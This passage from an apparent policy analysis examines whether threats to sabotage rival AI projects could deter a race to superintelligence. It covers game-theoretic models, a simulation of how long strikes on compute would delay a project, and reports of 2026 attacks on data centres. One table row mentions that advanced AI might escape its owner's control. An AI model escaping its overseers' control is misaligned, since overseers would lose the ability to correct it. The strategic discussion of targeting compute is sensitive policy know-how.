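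If the saboteur would lose 100 from the leader's dominance and 40 from attacking, including the risk of war, it will attack when the chance of success is above 40 percent. In the first row of the table, the leader races and the saboteur attacks if that chance is between 40 and 91 percent. This outcome is more likely if both states believe that the winner takes everything, because the belief gives the leader more reason to race and the saboteur more reason to attack.

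In war games about AI that Abecassis has seen, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides continued development more slowly. He had not yet seen even unrestricted sabotage halt AI development, though he had seen only a limited number of games.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money protecting its project instead of doing research. It might choose less dangerous methods if rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous ones. If it refused all talks, its rivals would know what it intended. These are real benefits, but the threat would be shaping the race without preventing it.

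### How far the nuclear comparison goes

MAD and MAIM both depend on each side being able to hurt the other. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that AI lacks or may lack most of them.

| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable reason to respond | AI improves gradually, with no obvious moment to act |
| Both sides can see missiles coming | A state might hide a project or spread it over many sites |
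| The victim knows who attacked | The attacker may be able to conceal its identity |
| Enough weapons survive to strike back | Nobody knows what would survive an attack that used advanced AI |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and the owner can rebuild |
| Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves | Advanced AI might escape its owner's control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think about AI in these terms |

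Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of these features don't matter for MAIM, because it doesn't involve retaliation. A state sabotages a project when it sees a threat, as the United States has done with Iran's nuclear programme, so it doesn't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike or a way to identify an attacker. They are right about how MAIM works, but their reply also shows how much it differs from MAD. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses MAD's logic, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to stand ready to do so. Iran is also a poor guide to how a nuclear-armed superpower would react.

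Another difference from MAD is that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals act might be able to block their attacks from then on, whereas a state that launches a nuclear attack gains nothing because retaliation destroys it. Rehman and colleagues conclude that a state that races fast enough could in effect cancel its rival's threat. In a close race, this gives the leader a reason to speed up and the other side a reason to attack early.

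### Where to draw the line

A threat needs a *red line*, an act that will provoke a response. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest an *intelligence recursion*, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. MIRI's essay objects that states will reach this point gradually. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too, so there may be no separate project to forbid. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

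The same essay warns that a recursion is roughly the last moment when a rival could respond. Abecassis thinks the recursion might move too fast for anyone to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals would have time to react, but say that states could agree on earlier red lines if there were not enough time.

They also deny that red lines have to be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid with one. Delaney similarly argues that Russia might fly its aircraft more aggressively near NATO countries if it were sure nobody would shoot them down.

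These comparisons probably make vague threats look more useful than they would be for AI. A state can avoid attacking a power grid by doing nothing, but an AI company gets closer to a recursion through the ordinary work of improving its products, and would have to stop that work to be sure of not crossing a vague line. Small acts of sabotage could show where the line is, but only if the victim recognises them as sabotage and knows who is responsible.

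MIRI's essay would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Both are easier to see than a model's abilities. The world would have to forgo some benefits of advanced AI, because the aim would be to prevent its development altogether.

The essay also finds a circular argument in the original proposal. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. They might instead have to threaten targets unconnected with dangerous AI, which the other side would see as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect intelligence agencies to spy on rival projects whatever happens, so a crude version of the threat could come first and inspections later. Spying may be enough to start that process if it reveals more than Arnold expects.

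### Can the balance be stable?

If China could see whether the United States was racing and could reliably stop it, MAIM would have a stable outcome. The United States would hold back because racing would bring an attack, and China would then have no reason to attack.

The outcome is different if China can't see whether the United States is racing. Suppose China loses 20 by attacking and would lose 100 from American dominance. It attacks if it thinks the chance that the United States is racing is above 20 percent. If the United States always held back, China would never attack, so the United States could race safely and would do so. If the United States always raced, China would always attack, and the United States would do better to hold back. In the only equilibrium, the United States races 20 percent of the time and China attacks some of the time, occasionally hitting a project that was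 no threat.

Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. It supports Hendrycks and Khoja's emphasis on transparency, since better visibility would create a stable outcome where there is otherwise none, but it also supports critics who doubt that states will have this visibility when they need it. Rehman and colleagues expect each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja blame such dangers on the race itself.

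Mazarr proposes an alternative called *Resilient Equilibrium*. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also invest in intelligence, keep up in AI, and make its society harder to damage. He favors dispersing, concealing and hardening AI infrastructure, but Hendrycks and Khoja fear that doing so would cause panic.

The disagreement is largely about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects a thousand small steps and uneven progress, with strong results in some fields years before others, so no single step would give a state total dominance. In that case, there would be no obvious moment for sabotage, but also less need for it. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a recursion, with AI developing better AI, could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. States would then have very little time to use the threat of sabotage well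 when it mattered most.

Slowing the race could itself be dangerous. In the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before human-level AI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's abilities and plans. A successful threat of sabotage would prolong that period. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same volume, because he thinks speed leads developers to neglect safety.

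### When sabotage is the best move

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Their economies would grow most if both cooperated, but in a single round each state does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage.

For example, suppose that each state gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Sabotage is then the better choice whether the other state cooperates (4 instead of 3) or sabotages (1 instead of 0). Each state therefore uses sabotage to get ahead rather than to deter, even when its rival was prepared to cooperate.

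Root then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that come from AI breakthroughs. Each of these makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition often helps in textbook games. In the example, if one act of sabotage leads to sabotage in every later round, cooperation can last if each round matters to the states at least a third as much as the one before it.

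But a wonder weapon can undo this benefit. If successful sabotage lets a state get the weapon first and is worth 12 instead of 4, the benefit remains only when each round matters at least 82 percent as much as the one before it. And if the weapon lets its owner end the contest for good, there may be no later round in which to punish that state.

Root's final version includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. These risks could give both states a reason to cooperate to keep dangerous AI from spreading.

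### Why fear of disaster may not stop a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a less hopeful conclusion about shared danger. In Tan's model, two states decide when to deploy a human-level or more capable AI system. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and produces a value *V*, of which the other state gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state *D*. Waiting allows more safety research, which raises *π*. The expected payoffs are

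First state = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Second state = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same whether a state goes first or second, so it drops out of the comparison. If the second state gets nothing (*S* = 0), going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose that deployment costs 10, the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, and a disaster would cost each state 100. A state does better by deploying first than second if the AI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying first has a positive expected value only if the AI is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the *suicide region*. If the AI is worth 30, the first state expects to lose 6 and the second expects to lose 20, so each would rather be first. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the upper threshold rises to 262.5 but the lower one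 stays at 12.5, so the greater danger widens the region without making either state more willing to wait.

Nuclear deterrence is different because a state that doesn't strike first stays at peace as long as its rival doesn't strike either, whereas a state that stops racing can still be caught in a disaster its rival causes. With the same numbers, a first strike would make sense only if the prize were worth more than 37.5, or more than 262.5 if retaliation were ten times as destructive. Fear of retaliation therefore restrains a nuclear power in a way that fear of a shared accident doesn't restrain a racer.

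The race gets worse when a state trusts its own safety methods more than its rival's. If it thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 75 percent, the value above which it prefers to go first falls from 12.5 to 6.25.

Tan's result assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the first state doesn't. At a value of 30, a state that was certain its rival would wait forever would also wait, because it would lose 6 by deploying and nothing by waiting. But if both expect the AI to become more valuable, each knows that the other will want to deploy once the value passes 37.5, so each has a reason to deploy slightly earlier. The same reasoning keeps moving deployment earlier, until the value at which they deploy is 12.5.

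Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study the choice before a race begins. According to Tan, they find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of going first. Fear of disaster may help keep a race from starting, even if it can't stop one already under way.

In Tan's model the second state can't stop the first, but under MAIM it could. If sabotage stopped half of all attempts before deployment, the prize that makes going first attractive would have to double in value, from 12.5 to 25. If it stopped nine in ten, the prize would have to be worth 125. Sabotage can therefore deter a state that isn't deterred by fear of an accident, but a state that expects an enormous prize may still go first.

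### What the models leave out

In Root's model, states choose between cooperation and sabotage, and in Tan's they choose when to deploy. In the example used for Root's game, mutual sabotage gives the two states a total of 2 and cooperation gives them 6. If they could compensate each other, any division of the 6 that gave each at least 1 would leave both at least as well off as under mutual sabotage. Neither model includes offers, so neither can show whether private information or a commitment problem stops the states from reaching such a deal or keeping it.

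Offers would also change Tan's result. Tan suggests that the leader share the AI's value. In the example above, the suicide region disappears if the second state is sure of getting 40 percent of that value, or about 49 percent if the disaster is ten times as bad. But the leader would have to promise this share before it had the AI and hand it over afterwards, so the commitment problem returns. Tan's other remedy is to make whoever deploys unsafe AI pay for the damage, but no court could collect from a superpower.

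MAIM has a similar gap. A threat to sabotage a project works only if its owner expects to be safe after stopping, so the owner will want to know what its rival will stop in return. Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage partly as a way to enforce agreements, since wary states won't accept a halt unless they can detect and block violations. But they also say that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, and *Demonstrating Restraint* objects that Hendrycks and Khoja don't consider how a state might earn that trust. Sabotage looks more promising as a penalty for breaking a deal than as a substitute for one, because a deal can clearly define what is prohibited and give both sides something to lose.

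States with little compute of their own can still threaten sabotage. Delaney thinks that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no realistic chance of catching up. It could threaten cyberattacks, covert damage to data centres or the theft of models, backed by its nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a state might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Because the state has no large AI programme, the United States can't deter it by threatening to destroy one, and the state can't offer to limit one in exchange for American restraint. Any retaliation would have to hit something else, and a deal would have to give the state access to AI or security guarantees in return for a promise to leave other countries' data centres alone. A small state without nuclear weapons has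 less to threaten, unless it controls something that the leaders need. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold ASML's machines, which would slow the production of new chips but leave existing data centres running.

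## How much delay would strikes on compute buy?

A strike on data centres would probably delay a project rather than stop it, whereas the examples so far have assumed that sabotage either stops a project or fails. The owner would still have its trained models, its researchers and any surviving chips, and it could buy more chips. How much the threat is worth in a negotiation depends largely on how long the delay would last.

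### A simulation of strikes

In 2026 the researcher Felix Choussat built a model to estimate the delay. It measures progress in *effective compute*, or computation adjusted for software efficiency. The defender needs a certain amount of effective compute to train an AI that can take over AI research, and more to train a superintelligent one. The attacker tries to keep the defender below both thresholds for as long as possible.

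The model takes its forecast of chip supply from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. It uses Epoch AI's data for how each country's chips are spread across its sites. China's share starts at about 14 percent of the world total and falls to 9 percent by the time of the strike, because the model assumes that the United States partly cuts off China's access to imported, smuggled and rented chips. The rate of software progress comes from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model in which AI gradually takes over the work of improving AI.

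Choussat removes compute from this forecast and measures how much later the defender reaches its target. The runs vary the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hits chip production, whether the attacks continue, and whether the defender pools its surviving compute.

| Scale of attack | What the attacker does | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres only | Destroys 50 to 90 percent of installed compute once | Very short |
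| Minimal, chip supply only | Destroys factories that make and package advanced chips | At its peak, nearly ten times as long as for data centres alone, but short if the attack comes late |
| Medium | Does both at once | Little higher at its peak, but declines more slowly as the attack comes later |
| Maximal | Does both, then keeps destroying 90 percent of new compute every month | Much longer |

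Choussat estimates that a lasting 90 percent cut in the leading developer's compute, combined with an attack on chip supply, would delay superintelligence by about seven and a half years if the attack comes early. The delay falls to about six months if the attack comes just as the developer would have finished training.

### Why losing 90 percent is not enough

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its stock grows at Dean's rate, so it will add 125 units over the next year. An attack that destroys 90 units leaves it with 10, but if it keeps building on schedule, it will be back to 100 in less than ten months. The table compares this attack with one that permanently stops 90 percent of new production.

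| Years after the attack | No attack | 90% of installed compute destroyed | 90% of new production stopped | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 225 | 135 | 113 | 23 |
| 2 | 506 | 416 | 141 | 51 |
| 3 | 1,139 | 1,049 | 204 | 114 |

Destroying installed compute leaves the defender 90 units below its planned stock every year. Because the planned stock keeps growing, that shortfall shrinks from 40 percent of the plan after one year to 8 percent after three. Stopping production has no effect on the first day but leaves the defender 82 percent below its planned stock after three years. An attack on chip supply can therefore cause a long delay only if it comes early, before most of the chips the defender needs are running.

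New chips arrive at about this pace. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps produce Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before. That is more computing power than Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, contains.

### The last year before superintelligence

In Choussat's scenarios, an attack in the last year of development never delayed the project by more than three years. Apart from the chips already installed, the main reason is that once AI systems do most AI research, software improves so fast that the project needs less and less hardware to reach the same result.

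Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. At a steady rate, that is a tenfold gain every two months, so two months of progress would make up for losing 90 percent of the chips. In practice the delay would be longer, because the AI researchers and their experiments run on the same chips and would slow down too.

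Choussat summarises the effect of strikes as a delay of roughly one to five years, which seems to conflict with the three-year limit. The limit probably applies only to attacks in the final year, while the summary also covers earlier ones. Some delays would fall outside the one-to-five-year range. The estimated delay is seven and a half years for an early and lasting cut, and less than one year for a single strike on data centres or any strike at the very end.

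An attack would therefore be most effective early, when a government has the least evidence that it needs to attack, and would achieve much less once the danger was obvious.

### Pooling what survives

A country's compute is normally divided among many companies, and much of it serves customers. After an attack, the government could take over what was left and give it to the leading AI project. Choussat assumes that this project would receive 90 percent of the surviving compute and of everything built later, and would use all of it for research.

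Suppose the leading project had 20 of the country's 100 units of compute before an attack that destroyed half of the country's total. Pooling would give the project 45 of the remaining 50 units, more than twice what it started with. The attacker would have to destroy about 78 percent of the country's compute to leave the project with less than before. The model assumes that 37 percent of the leading company's compute was serving customers, so if only research compute counts, the attacker would have to destroy about 86 percent.

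In Choussat's runs, pooling chips in one project almost cancels the effect of the medium attack. After an attack on chip supply alone, pooling can leave the leading project with more compute than it would have had without the attack. For example, China might blockade Taiwan to slow American AI, but the blockade could frighten Washington into concentrating its chips in one project, which would speed that project up.

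This result probably overstates how well a defender could recover. Chips of different makes, scattered over distant sites, would be harder to use together than a single large cluster, and the rest of the economy would lose most of its AI services. Pooling compute also offsets a strike only if the state would not have pooled it anyway. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to centralise its compute so that at least one Chinese laboratory can come close to American ones. If China does so before an attack, it will have little left to pool. The United States could gain more from pooling because its compute is spread over several competing companies.

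### Why China's threat is weaker

Choussat concludes that an American strike on China's compute would be very difficult and a Chinese strike on America's almost infeasible. China would have to destroy many more sites with armed forces less able to operate far from home. An attack on the chip supply would also hurt China, which still depends on legal and smuggled Nvidia chips. American retaliation would then probably leave China further behind than before.

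Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 9. If each destroys 90 percent of the other's stock, the ratio between them stays the same, but China has less than one unit left and a much smaller industry to replace what it lost. China also has more reason to want a delay, because it is behind. China's threat to strike American compute, which would matter most for restraining the American lead, is therefore harder to carry out than the American threat.

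### How far to trust the estimate

The most important assumption is that the defender keeps building as fast as before. Choussat makes this assumption to test whether an attacker could stop a state determined to continue. A government that stopped building to negotiate, or had to spend its money on a wider war, would take longer to recover.

The model also assumes that funding continues. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts compute spending by America's largest technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026, or about 2 percent of GDP. Private investors and insurers would be reluctant to fund or insure buildings that a foreign power had just shown it could destroy. The government might step in, and could probably afford to, but any gap in funding would lengthen the delay.

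New construction may slow down even without an attack. Epoch AI's projection of compute growth assumes that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock adds about a year to the time it takes to get more. A defender would then replace its losses more slowly than in Choussat's model. So far, though, growth has kept up with Dean's forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, which is close to the 17.1 million in Stanford's AI Index. Dean's forecast for the end of 2026 is 40 million, and Nvidia's expected output for that year would be almost enough to reach that by itself.

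Fast software progress shortens the delay, but this assumption has the weakest evidence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes many of its settings as intuitive guesses, and one of its developers trusts its estimate of when the final stage begins more than its estimate of how fast that stage goes. In some of its simulations, AI reaches superintelligence within months of taking over AI research. In others, progress stalls until more compute arrives, and a strike during the stall would cause a much longer delay.

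In a modified version of the same forecasting model, a developer with a tenth of the compute would take about six times as long to get from one level of AI to another, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8 times. A project one year from superintelligence would then need six years, a delay of five years. This is longer than Choussat's three-year limit, probably because the modified model holds compute constant after the cut, whereas Choussat's defender keeps adding chips.

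Other estimates are both higher and lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that if compute grew half as fast, the length of tasks AI can complete would also grow half as fast. It treats software progress as largely a product of compute, so a lasting cut would do more harm than in a model where software can advance without more compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth only one to two years. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened its export controls. This may be partly because a follower can copy the leader. A leader whose compute had been struck could not do the same unless its rival overtook it.

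The assumption that the attacks succeed makes the delay look too long. Destroying 90 percent of a large country's compute would mean hitting dozens of places in a nuclear-armed state without starting a nuclear war. Together, the assumptions about the defender probably make Choussat's delays too short for a state that hesitates, but the model still gives good reason to doubt that a single strike could stop a state that acts without hesitation.

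### Hardening and dispersal

A defender can also prepare for strikes. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of compute a national security priority because government and defence systems increasingly depend on AI. Stronger buildings, air defences and spare power supplies would reduce the damage from each attack, and a reserve of chips kept elsewhere would shorten recovery.

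Dispersing compute across more sites would force an attacker to strike more targets, but it might not hide them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as about 10,000. Splitting Colossus 2 into sites of that smaller size would create almost 150. An attacker might find most of them, but destroying them would take a much bigger campaign, which would be harder to present as a limited action. Dispersal would also cost the owner more money and slow the links between its chips.

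A strike would encourage these defences. Choussat expects the victim to move its leading projects into hardened sites under military control and to give priority to AI that could defeat the attacker. The attacker would then know less about the project it feared. If the attacker had struck to gain time for safety research, it would have made that research harder by driving AI development into secret military programmes.

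### What a delay is worth in bargaining

In the earlier example, a state lost 100 from its rival's dominance and 40 from attacking. If an attack ended the danger for good, the state's war payoff would be −40. If the attack only bought time, and the state had a 60 percent chance of using it to escape domination, its war payoff would be −80, and the rival could satisfy it with a much smaller concession. If the chance of escape were only 30 percent, the war payoff would be −110, which is worse than the −100 from doing nothing. The threat to attack would then not be credible, and the rival would not need to concede anything.

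A strike on compute is more likely to put a lagging state ahead when the race is close. A state that is three months behind and delays its rival by a year gains a nine-month lead, while a state that is two years behind would still be a year behind after the same strike. Retaliation can erase the first state's lead. If the rival's counterstrike delays that state by ten months, it gains only two months overall and remains one month behind.

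Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI improves gradually, military intervention or coercion could halt a project before it gave its owner a decisive advantage. Choussat's results suggest that the halt would last only as long as the attacks or threats continued, unless the two sides used the time to reach a deal. But an attack is a bad way to begin talks, because it gives the victim proof that its rival is dangerous, and the victim would try to evade any inspections imposed by force.

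Delay may be more useful to a nuclear-armed state with no large AI projects of its own. Choussat notes that such a state might threaten both leading AI states in order to prolong the period when its weapons still give it bargaining power.

Strikes buy less time as superintelligence approaches, so the threat of them weakens every month. The leading state has a reason to prolong negotiations while it keeps building, and its rival has a reason to strike before the opportunity disappears. This is a commitment problem of the kind Powell describes, because the leader cannot easily promise to honour a concession once the threat that forced it has weakened.

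Governments could learn more about these choices before a crisis. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI. It also recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. If theft worked, it would help a state that is behind catch up without the risks of bombing. It could also help a state that had lost its data centres recover some of the lost time.

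## What happened when data centres were attacked in 2026?

Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centres in 2026. Each did so in a war already under way, and none hit a leading AI project of a nuclear-armed peer. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of how the United States or China would respond to a strike on its most advanced compute. They are better evidence of how easily drones can disable a data centre, how long repairs take, and whether retaliation stops the attacks.

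### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February, and Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to Georgia Tech, no country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime before. An AWS site in Bahrain was also damaged, but Iran may not have aimed at it, since AWS said that a drone had struck nearby.

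Cloud companies spread work over several "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centres, so that a single failure doesn't stop a service. This protection failed in the Gulf because the attacks damaged several sites at once (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). The strikes also cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage.

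AWS advised customers of its Bahrain region to move elsewhere after the first damage in March. Most had done so by the time a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. On 15 September, six months after the first damage, AWS said it had exhausted every option for recovering what customers had left in Bahrain. It also couldn't restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones.

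Iran also threatened sites it had not yet hit. Its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Goldman in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first part of a huge AI campus that the Emirates is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies. The video included a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. The site's location was not public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

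On 21 July Iran fired missiles at Amazon's site in Bahrain. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had been offline since April, so the attack probably interrupted few services, though it may have added to the cost of rebuilding. The United States hit a data centre inside Iran. Goldman describes this strike as a response to Iran's attacks but doesn't name the site or give a date. By August the two countries had attacked at least five data centres between them.

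### What Iran gained

Iran presented the attacks as a response to American bombing of civilian sites, according to Gândul's *Iranul vrea să atace cablurile de internet subacvatice și centrele de date*, a Romanian news report. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus*, an Iranian newspaper account, blames the Emirates for hosting American forces. The implied demand was that Washington stop the war and that the Gulf states stop helping it. Iran didn't demand compute or a limit on anyone else's. It could apply pressure by attacking data centres because they were valuable and within reach, like the refineries and tourist sites it also attacked.

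Hostilities largely ended in June, when Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding. The strikes on data centres probably contributed little to the agreement, because Iran was also disrupting oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, which pushed up prices worldwide.

The memorandum didn't keep data centres safe either. Iran justified the July attack by saying that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. A ceasefire doesn't remove that grievance, because Amazon keeps its military contracts in peacetime. Nobody has dated the retaliatory American strike on the Iranian centre, so it is impossible to say whether Iran's July attack came before it or despite it.

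The threat to Stargate UAE had an effect, although a September Reuters report described no attack on the site. The map was a fairly convincing signal, because Iran had to know where the campus was to draw it. The Emirates had begun reviewing its plans soon after the first missiles fell. It will probably build a network of data centres across the country instead of one campus of 26 square kilometres, and it is considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls.

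Tehran Times presents the redesign as a victory. Iran certainly imposed a cost, but none of these reports mentions an Emirati concession over American bases or chips. The Emirates chose to reduce the damage a future attack could do, which would also weaken future Iranian threats. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was going to plan. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay the project.

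Private companies may be easier to deter than the government. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the campus, had still not signed a lease in September. The war may not be the reason, since OpenAI had also not signed one in the nine months between the project's announcement in May 2025 and the start of the fighting. Insurance is clearer evidence. Goldman reports that the cost of insuring data centres is rising steeply, and Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh said some insurers were uncomfortable taking on certain risks.

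In October Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that data centres, AI facilities and communications cables in the region could come under attack if war with the United States broke out again, according to UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on data centers and cables*. This was the closest of the year's threats to deterrence as the theory describes it, because Rezaei named the act that would bring punishment and Iran had already shown that it could carry it out.

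### Russia and Ukraine

Russian forces began attacking Ukrainian data centres in mid-September. On 23 September they destroyed a Kyiv centre belonging to the web-hosting company MiroHost. Two days later they damaged one belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup, and on 26 September they hit a Cosmonova centre, whose shutdown interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reports that the attacks had cut off 100,000 households by then.

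Russia's defence ministry called the campaign a "forced digital detox" and said the sites served the Ukrainian army. On 6 October it announced hits on four more data centres, which Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026) lists. Ukraine struck back two days later.

| Date | Ukraine's target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Complete shutdown |
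| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules disabled |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Operations halted |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | No effect on operations, according to a senior executive |
| 18 October | VKontakte, St Petersburg | Little detail from the company |

Yandex is Russia's largest internet company, Sberbank its largest bank and VKontakte its equivalent of Facebook. The dates come from *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, and the results at the Yandex sites come from Meduza (2026).

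Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, described the first strike as retaliation, saying "We hit back" (Meduza, *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’*, 2026). An unnamed senior official similarly said that Ukraine wanted to show Russia that two could play this game.

Russia kept attacking data centres. On 19 October, the day after the strike in St Petersburg, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup centre, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). On 2 December, Russian drones hit a data centre in Dnipro, according to *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) by the Russian technology site CNews. Eight weeks after Ukraine's first reply, there was no sign of a truce over data centres.

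Retaliation in kind might still have slowed Russia down, but the published counts are too poor to show whether it did. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) counts six strikes on five centres in October, based on the defence ministry's claims, but omits all four centres that Sputnik itself had reported on 6 October.

Retaliation might not have worked here, for two reasons. Punishment restrains an opponent only if the opponent expects it to stop in return for better behaviour, and Zelensky named no condition under which Ukraine would stop. Data centres were also a small part of the war. Russia was already bombing Ukraine's power grid, and Ukraine was hitting Russian oil refineries and warehouses, so sparing data centres would have saved each side only a fraction of its losses. Two states at peace would have more to lose from the first exchange of strikes, so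 retaliation might deter them better.

### How far the work could move

The attacks did most harm where companies had no usable backups out of the attacker's range. MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and losing its Kyiv centre affected only about one customer in 20, according to Stokel-Walker in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* Datagroup's services kept running from backup sites after the September attack. Other Ukrainian organisations had put critical data on servers in allied countries.

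Ukraine hit three of Yandex's six data centres in four days. Yandex had rehearsed the loss of only one, and Russian law requires companies to store their data in Russia. Payments, taxis, email and navigation failed across the country, and some courts postponed hearings. The failures also disrupted services that diabetics use to monitor their blood sugar, and people in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis through Yandex.

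AI training is harder to move than a bank's records, because a company can cheaply keep a copy of a database in another country, but a second supercomputer costs as much as the first. Ukraine struck Yandex's site in Sasovo, which housed two of the three supercomputers the company uses to train AI models, and also struck the site that housed the third. As of 12 October, nobody outside Yandex knew whether the machines had survived.

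Analysts disagree about how much the strikes matter. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, said they set Russia far behind in the AI race. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicts hardly any effect on the global race, because one estimate already put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China. Both can be right, because the supercomputers' Nvidia A100 chips are older than the H100 but still hard for Russia to replace under sanctions.

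The strikes were also only a partial test of a campaign against frontier compute. Kaluga, Yandex's largest data centre, has a design capacity of 63 megawatts, about a twentieth of the power supply for computing at Colossus 2. A few drones disabled much of one company's network, but Russia had few AI chips, so it could not respond by pooling a large surviving stock in one project, a response that is very important in Choussat's simulation.

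### Competing accounts of the damage

Attackers tended to claim more damage than owners admitted. Iranian state media said the July missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's site in Bahrain. Amazon declined to comment on that attack, although satellite images showed extensive damage. In a September statement, Amazon conceded that the data was lost but promised a further update on Bahrain in early 2027, which suggests that it had not given up on the region.

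The claim that Ukraine disabled several modules at Kaluga comes from Fire Point, which made the drones, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Fire Point has an interest in its drones looking effective. Yandex said little, and may not have known much at first. On the evening of the Sasovo strike, it could not say whether the equipment could be repaired.

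Outside analysts had to infer the damage from the outages. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, said that nobody really knew how bad the damage was, but that it was probably substantial because two of the data centres were still switched off. He expected replacing the equipment to be slow, since Russia has to import most of it despite sanctions and high world demand. Most experts the Associated Press consulted predicted that repairs would take months, if not years.

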